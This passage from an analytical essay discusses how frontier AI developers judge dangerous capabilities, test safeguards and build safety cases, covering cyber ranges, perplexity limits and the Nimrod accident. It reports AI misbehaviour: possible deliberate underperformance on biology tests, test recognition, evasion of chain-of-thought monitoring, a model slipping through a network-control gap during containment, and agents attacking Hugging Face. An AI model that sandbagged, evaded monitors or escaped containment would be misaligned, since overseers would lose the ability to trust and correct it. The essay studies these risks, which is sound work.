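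Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary "High" rating for cyber attacks.

### Below, above or not ruled out

The two biology trials show how much such a classification depends on where the threshold is. Suppose a developer had set it at doubling a novice's chance of success. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the models' effect on a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models might have reached that threshold, but they would have fallen short of a tripling. For accuracy on computer-based problems, the interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87 times, which is above a doubling but leaves a tripling uncertain. Developers'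 thresholds mostly use phrases such as "significantly help", so people could still dispute whether a model had reached one even after a precise trial.

| Finding | What it justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be below | Release without safeguards against that harm, until the model, its tools or the ways of using it change | Other harms, and routes that nobody tested |
| Not ruled out | The safeguards that a model above the threshold would need, and more testing | Whether the model is dangerous at all |
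| Shown to be above | Release only if there is separate evidence that the safeguards are good enough | How much harm would follow if they failed |

Applying safeguards whenever danger has not been ruled out gives developers a better incentive to test carefully. A small or careless trial produces a wide interval, which is less likely to rule out danger and so makes safeguards more likely. If a company needed safeguards only after someone had shown that its model was dangerous, such a trial would help it avoid them. However, a company with safeguards already in place has less reason to pay for the trial that would settle the question.

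### From "High" to "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the next cyber threshold. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and changed its judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, "without a person guiding each step". Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

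Two more decisions followed in November. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Exploits for real software are more persuasive evidence than scores on exercises. But the figures are the company's own, and they don't show how much of the work the model did without guidance.

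OpenAI then published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. According to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models are Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first externally released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research.

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people with basic training, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could be far more destructive. Anthropic judges that its strongest models have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still places the model below CB-2.

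Those two statements can both be true, because a model may help a capable group a great deal without enabling the kind of weapon that CB-2 describes. A model below CB-2 could therefore still contribute to serious harm. Its classification means that Anthropic does not think it needs the next set of safeguards. The case for releasing Mythos 5 depends on the safeguards it already has.

| Date | Model | Developer's decision | Finding |
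|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Not ruled out |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Not ruled out |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2 not reached | Judged to be below |
| August 2026 | Astra, before release | Possibly Critical in cyber | Not ruled out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Judged to be above |
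| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cyber, High for AI self-improvement | Judged to be above |

The last column has "judged" in three places because a developer's staff made those decisions by weighing the evidence. They did not compare a measured quantity with a fixed limit, as an assessor does for an intrinsically safe circuit.

### When the tests run out

A test can support the claim that a model lacks a capability only if the model fails it. Once a model passes every test, the results give only a lower bound on its capability, and the tests can't show how much more capable the next model is if it also passes them all.

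In 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reached the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. It gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only "at least 16 hours", and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve accurately requires failures on long tasks. If a suite had only six tasks longer than 16 hours, the estimate could depend heavily on whether the model happened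 to pass three of them or five.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved one called The Last Ones in April 2026. That range contained a complex but known route for an attacker. For its successor, Zero Energy, the institute's staff tried to build a secure company network and planted no route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

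AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) covers three OpenAI models tested with their cyber safeguards switched off. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no network login details. Without being told how, it had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's chief administrator account.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
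|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Given 12 successes in a row, GPT-6.2 Astra probably succeeds on at least 78% of such runs, leaving aside any that did not finish. If its true success rate were lower, the chance of 12 straight successes would be below about 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The rate hardly matters for a claim that a model "cannot" do this, because a single genuine success refutes it. Even 50 failures without a success would not rule out a 6% chance of success per attempt.

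Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the range was easier to attack than a real company's network. No people or AI systems were responding to the attack, one set of Windows protections was off, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

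These caveats weaken the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company, but they don't restore the claim that it couldn't. That claim would have to rest on the defences, with evidence that the missing protections, such as a security team watching the network, would reliably stop the model.

Zero Energy is still useful for testing weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which is some evidence that it can't attack a network like this one on its own. AISI plans to build a version with stronger isolation, and to test separately what a model can do from outside the network and after getting in. But if a range takes five months to build and existing models can solve it by the time its results are published, AISI will struggle to keep its tests ahead of the models.

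Low scores are also becoming harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. Its results on high-level biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz wonders whether the decline was deliberate. There is no direct evidence that it was, and small declines happen for ordinary reasons. Still, a developer who wanted to use a low score to show that a model lacks a capability would now have to rule out deliberate underperformance.

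### Evidence for safeguards

After OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical, it had to argue that safeguards would prevent a serious cyber attack, because it could no longer argue that the model was too weak for one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines the safeguards for each stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

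Capability tests provide little evidence about whether these safeguards work. AISI ran its tests with the cyber safeguards off, so the results can't show how often those safeguards would have stopped the attack. To evaluate the safeguards, testers have to try to get past the filters, check whether monitors detect a misbehaving model, pose as customers who should fail the vetting, and try to steal the weights.

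The number of attackers also matters more when a developer relies on safeguards than when the model lacks the dangerous capability. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and a service receives 50,000 such requests a year, 50 will get through. The developer needs to know both the miss rate and the number of dangerous requests, and attackers will work to raise the miss rate.

The early evidence on OpenAI's safeguards is mixed. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-6.2 card that it had found the models easier to trick into answering high-risk requests, and had adjusted what they refuse. It also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This monitoring involves a person or another model reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting these results plainly but expects the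 monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Filters and monitoring also work only while the developer keeps control of the weights. Fakti.bg reports that AISI thinks models with published weights may have comparable cyber abilities in 2027. Protection would then depend mostly on the organisations under attack. The National Cyber Security Centre has already advised organisations to redo any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

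### Warnings or revised promises?

The thresholds arguably worked. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections before anyone had shown that their models were dangerous. OpenAI then raised its cyber rating from precautionary High to Critical in seven months, and limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. Without thresholds written in advance, the companies could more easily have explained away each new result.

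The opposing case is that developers changed their commitments as their models approached the point where those commitments would be burdensome. In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports.

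In September, Altman said such policies, including OpenAI's own, were useful in their time but too focused on the release of finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI now also prepares safety cases before major reinforcement learning runs. This revision made the policy stricter in at least one respect, because it added checks at a stage where harm can already occur.

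Companies have also stopped work when no binding pledge required it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks because it had not met the higher standard of safety and alignment it had decided to require. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research runs continued, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

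Both accounts seem right about different parts of the policies. The thresholds were good at prompting safeguards, which a company can add while still releasing its model. But Anthropic dropped the promise that could have forced it to stop. That may have been defensible, since a careful company that stops alone could lose its lead to a less careful one. Still, outsiders now have less to hold Anthropic to, and the company can end any delay it chooses to make. Amodei himself argues that voluntary measures are not enough and wants the requirements in federal law.

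### A shared limit based on perplexity

OpenAI responded to the competition problem a few hours after Amodei's announcement, and news outlets were covering its proposal on 1 December. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the limits could change as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

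The proposed measure is perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Better predictions give a lower L, and e⁻ᴸ is the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives values of L for several models. The probabilities below assume that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

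| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce important new results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

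Perplexity can remain informative after models have outgrown other tests, because a model can nearly always predict text a little better. Zero Energy, by contrast, became uninformative for the strongest models as soon as they solved it. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, before anyone has worked out which dangerous abilities to test for. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to set limits on.

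The most serious objection to using perplexity is that it misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that writing out reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's first High rating in biology fell within that period, so a limit based on perplexity alone would probably have given no warning of it. A developer could also stay under such a limit by putting more effort into later stages of training.

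Comparing L between companies would also be difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the sum of −ln p over a passage is 900 for two companies' models. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, L is 0.90 for the first and 1.00 for the second, even though both predicted the whole passage equally well. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the models' training data would still differ.

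Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the published curve is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible because OpenAI had little text that its models had not trained on.

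Even with perfect measurements, nobody would know which value is dangerous, whereas the current that ignites hydrogen is known and doesn't change. OpenAI noticed the abilities in the table after training each model, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which would appear where. The relationship between perplexity and ability may also change. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as perplexity approaches its unknown minimum.

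Developers could therefore use a perplexity limit as a signal to stop and check a model, but a model below the limit could still be dangerous. OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first threshold or explained who would enforce it. It wants that threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor their models, and says GPT-6.2 Astra has made such monitoring harder.

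## Can the three kinds of evidence be joined in one safety argument?

OpenAI's proposed limits would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient, and no single test can show that. A filter's measured miss rate is useful only if the testers knew which requests to try and customers get the filter that was tested. Engineers combine these different kinds of evidence in an assurance case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram the argument.

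### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts from a claim, such as "this vessel will not burst", and divides it into subclaims until each is narrow enough for evidence, such as a test result, to support it. Every step needs an argument that the subclaims or evidence justify the claim above.

A safety argument can easily omit the reasoning that links its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template covering cyber attacks, which goes directly from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel attack. The test results don't support that claim without an explanation of why the tests would have revealed a kind of attack that nobody has seen before.

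Suppose a developer plans to offer a model through its own service for six months. Its top claim is that the model will not enable anyone without technical training to shut down a water company's pumps. A minimal case could have three subclaims:

| Kind of evidence | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The developer's list includes every important route to the harm | Two separate hazard analyses, checked by people who run such pumps |
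| Capability | The model gives too little help for such a person to complete any listed route | Tests on tasks from each route, after serious elicitation |
| Process | The results are genuine and apply to the model that customers will use | A complete log of test runs, and matching fingerprints of the tested and released weights |

If all three are true, the model opens no important route. The argument also assumes that the weights stay secret and that nobody gives the model new tools.

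Without the hazard analysis, the developer might test only whether the model can find software weaknesses. The model could fail every such test, however many the developer ran, and still coach a caller to talk an employee into revealing a password.

If the developer skipped the capability tests, it would have good records and a good list of dangers, but it would not know whether the model could help with anything on the list. Without the process evidence, the test results might come from an earlier model, or from the one version in 20 that happened to pass.

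### Recording the reasons for doubt

People who want a release to go ahead have little reason to look for weaknesses in their own case. Bloomfield and Rushby make that search part of Assurance 2.0, their more rigorous form of the assurance case. Authors and reviewers record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, the evidence misleading or an argument invalid. The authors must answer each defeater, and the answer stays in the case.

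| Defeater | Subclaim in doubt | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hazard teams worked from the same list of past attacks | Hazard | Ask people with a different background to search without seeing the list |
| The model recognised the tests and did badly on purpose | Capability | Train it further on the tasks and test it again |
| Engineers gave the model a web browser after the tests | Process | Repeat the tests with the browser |

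Sometimes the people making the safety argument can refute a defeater. If they can't, they may be able to change the system or narrow the claim. Otherwise the doubt remains, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. British safety practice calls this person the risk owner. Making one person responsible makes it less likely that a doubt is overlooked because each department assumes another is handling it.

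An answer can have defeaters of its own. For example, the further training may have been poor. Bloomfield and Rushby would stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning that the reviewers are confident no further information would change their decision. That standard is very hard to meet for anything as opaque as a trained model.

The standard also depends on the decision the argument supports. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to consider how critical that decision is, as well as how critical the system is. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it needs a stronger case than a closed trial of the same model.

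### How much confidence survives?

Suppose that reviewers have worked through the defeaters and are 95% confident in each of the three subclaims. If the argument joining them is valid, the conclusion can be wrong only if at least one subclaim is false. The chance of that is at most

5% + 5% + 5% = 15%,

so the reviewers can guarantee only 85% confidence in the conclusion. If the three doubts were independent, the figure would be 0.95³, or about 86%. It would reach 95% only if the same mistake made all three subclaims false together.

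The guaranteed confidence falls as a case depends on more subclaims. With 20 necessary subclaims at 99% each, it is 80%. To guarantee 99% from three subclaims, the reviewers would need about 99.7% confidence in each. A failure-free record can raise confidence in some subclaims through conservative Bayesian inference, but probably not in the claim that a list of hazards is complete.

A 15% doubt about the argument is not a 15% chance of disaster, because the pumps may keep running even if a subclaim is false. But suppose a flawed case would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe. The doubt then contributes

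0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015,

or 0.15%. That is already more than the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of the highest acceptable chance.

Each necessary subclaim adds doubt, but a second argument for the same conclusion can reduce it. The developer might also argue that its filters and account checks would stop an attacker even if the model could help with the attack. The conclusion is then unsupported only if both arguments fail. If reviewers give each argument a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%.

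The two arguments may share an assumption, though. Both might rely on the model behaving in tests as it does with customers. Let s be the chance that the shared assumption is false, and r the chance that either argument fails for a reason of its own. The chance that both fail is

s + (1 − s)r².

| Doubt about the shared assumption | Total doubt about each argument | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
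| 0% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

This is the same effect as the plugged pipe that disabled both protections on the chemical vessel. Reviewers who don't know how much the doubts overlap have to allow for the full 10%, so they can't count on any benefit from the second argument. It is worth finding the shared assumptions before commissioning a third argument.

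These percentages are judgements, and people can easily adjust them until the total looks acceptable. The calculation can still show which doubt matters most and whether the stated parts could support a claim of 99% confidence.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. Nimrods had been in service for more than 30 years, and the design flaws had existed for much of that time.

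BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded in 2009 that careful work on it would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long. Producing the case therefore became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented its part as finished, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified. An open hazard is an unanswered defeater, so the doubts were on record, and the failure was in approving the case despite them.

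All the outward signs of assurance were present, including a large document, a hazard log and an independent adviser, so a reviewer who checked only that these existed would have found nothing wrong.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage this kind of failure. If engineers have to argue that a system is safe, confirmation bias will tend to make them notice evidence for that conclusion and discount evidence against it. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

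Defenders reply that people who approve a system have to conclude that it is safe enough, whether or not they write down why. A written argument at least gives critics something to attack. DO-178C doesn't state why its objectives are sufficient, so anyone who doubts that they are must first reconstruct the reasons, as Holloway and Graydon did. Defeaters are also a direct response to confirmation bias, because they give reviewers the job that Leveson wanted engineers to do.

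Haddon-Cave also wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He proposed replacing them with shorter "risk cases" that the people operating the aircraft could understand. The new name might have reminded the people writing them that they were looking for danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

Leveson seems right that the format creates a bias, and her critics seem right that better review can reduce it. But on the Nimrod, the independent adviser did not prevent the failure. Defeaters would not have helped much if the same people had filled them in, still believing that the aircraft was safe anyway. The lack of evidence she pointed out is also still a problem, since nobody seems to have run a good comparison between projects with and without safety cases.

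### Objections to safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but object to how AI researchers have used them. In their view, most AI safety cases begin when a model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests, such as firing birds at an engine, are only one step in the argument that the engine is safe.

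A safety case can influence the design if engineers start it early. Suppose they are choosing between a model that writes its reasoning in plain language and a slightly more capable one whose reasoning nobody can read. If they have to argue from the start that monitors will detect misbehaviour, they have a reason to choose the first. If they chose the second and only write the case a week before release, it is too late to do more than report that monitoring is difficult.

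The objection is somewhat too broad. *Safety cases for frontier AI* asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses steps across a system's life, but they find little detail in most of this research. They also dislike proposals for a separate case for each stage, such as pretraining, because a decision at one stage can undermine the argument for another.

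The top claim in their own sketch is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two dangerous possibilities, that the model might deceive its developers about its aims and that it might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they want controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The sketch illustrates the structure well, but its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it does not show that anyone could complete such a case for one real model.

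Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, has more basic doubts. He thinks writing a safety case has "bad epistemic effects" because it puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He would prefer them to collect evidence about the risk. Leveson makes a similar criticism. Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting such evidence throughout development is the purpose of a safety case.

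Greenblatt also doubts that companies will manage to write high-assurance safety cases for very powerful AI, meaning cases that show a company's total contribution to existential risk is below perhaps 0.25%. One obstacle is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it has a chance to pursue them. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, he might put the chance of scheming at about 3%, so the developer would need another argument strong enough to reduce the risk about twelvefold. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights from the most capable governments.

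Greenblatt puts companies' chance of making such a case below 20% if they build AI that surpasses the best human experts within about four years. These are one person's estimates, but the arithmetic shows how difficult the target is. A control argument with a 10% chance of being wrong would reduce the risk only tenfold, even if its failures were independent of the scheming.

He expects companies to continue without such a case, because they would fall behind competitors if they stopped for years. OpenAI and Anthropic have since been more willing to stop than his prediction might suggest, but their pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, so those pauses are weak evidence about whether companies would stop for several years.

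### What OpenAI asks for

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the documents it wants developers to prepare before continuing a major training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. OpenAI therefore does not claim that its current documents meet that standard.

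According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by OpenAI's own staff or by customers. Covering training partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late. But it also produces a safety case for a single stage, which Feakins and colleagues dislike, so someone still has to connect that case to the argument for release.

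The technical part covers how a developer trains a model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors what the model does. 卜 gives a fuller account in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Together the requirements call for all three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | What the guidelines ask for | What an outside reviewer would want to see |
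|---|---|---|
| Process | Reviews of the training data, logs that nobody can alter, and approval by senior leaders | The faults found in the data and the reasons for approval |
| Hazard | A colleague's written dissent and a full account of the remaining risks | The dissent, the training team's reply and the risks it accepted |
| Capability | Repeated attempts to break the containment, and measurements of the model's behaviour | How hard the testers tried and how often they succeeded |

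The dissent is a good way to counter confirmation bias because someone has to look for weaknesses in the case and estimate the risk separately, and the training team must respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a flaw in the containment, staff must start the plan for pausing every affected run. The Nimrod had no such rule linking its open hazards to a decision to stop flying.

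A veto works only if people are willing to use it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued that its problem was culture rather than a missing rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants AI companies to take the kind of care nuclear plants do. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Its guidelines make senior leaders' responsibility for a safety case part of their performance reviews. This could help, but the same leaders presumably also want the run to succeed.

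In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but he does not think completing every item would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list because a very capable model might find a route that isn't on it. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a barrier stopped it. That seems sensible, since the attempt is evidence against the claim that training gave the model acceptable aims.

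### What OpenAI has shown

In its account of 18 November, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It admits that it cannot yet rely fully on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it isolates models during training. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that containment was not enough by itself.

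In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby complained that company frameworks relied on adjusting the AI model itself, which they likened to a fox guarding a henhouse. Separate barriers and monitors improve on this, but their value depends on how independent they are of each other. OpenAI uses its own strongest models to look for ways out of the containment, so if a model deliberately overlooked a weakness, the tests would make the barrier look stronger than it was.

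OpenAI has published some facts that could support such a case. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports two of them from the November account. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and began after a model got through a gap in the network controls. The company has built a central control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

The 35 seconds covers only the last step. Suppose a monitor takes one minute to notice a problem and the person on call has ten minutes to respond. A model could then act for more than 11 minutes before it stopped. To judge whether the control is fast enough, a reviewer would need the detection and response times and an estimate of what the model could do in that time.

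Both publications describe safeguards and procedures, but neither sets out a completed safety case for a particular run, with the evidence, dissent and remaining doubts, that an outsider could check claim by claim. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of the containment could help someone defeat it. However, this secrecy leaves outsiders having to trust OpenAI's judgement that the evidence is sufficient.

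Independent assessors may reduce the need for that trust. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four organisations access to some of its models, code, data and staff. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will put six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

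1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These claims are specific enough for a reviewer to attach defeaters to them, but the doubts can overlap. The evidence for the third is that nobody has found an attempt, which is persuasive only if the fourth is true. The second is similarly weak if a model can recognise a test and hide its reasoning. A single doubt about detection therefore weakens three of the four claims, so reviewers shouldn't treat them as separate confirmations.

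Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it cannot establish independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.
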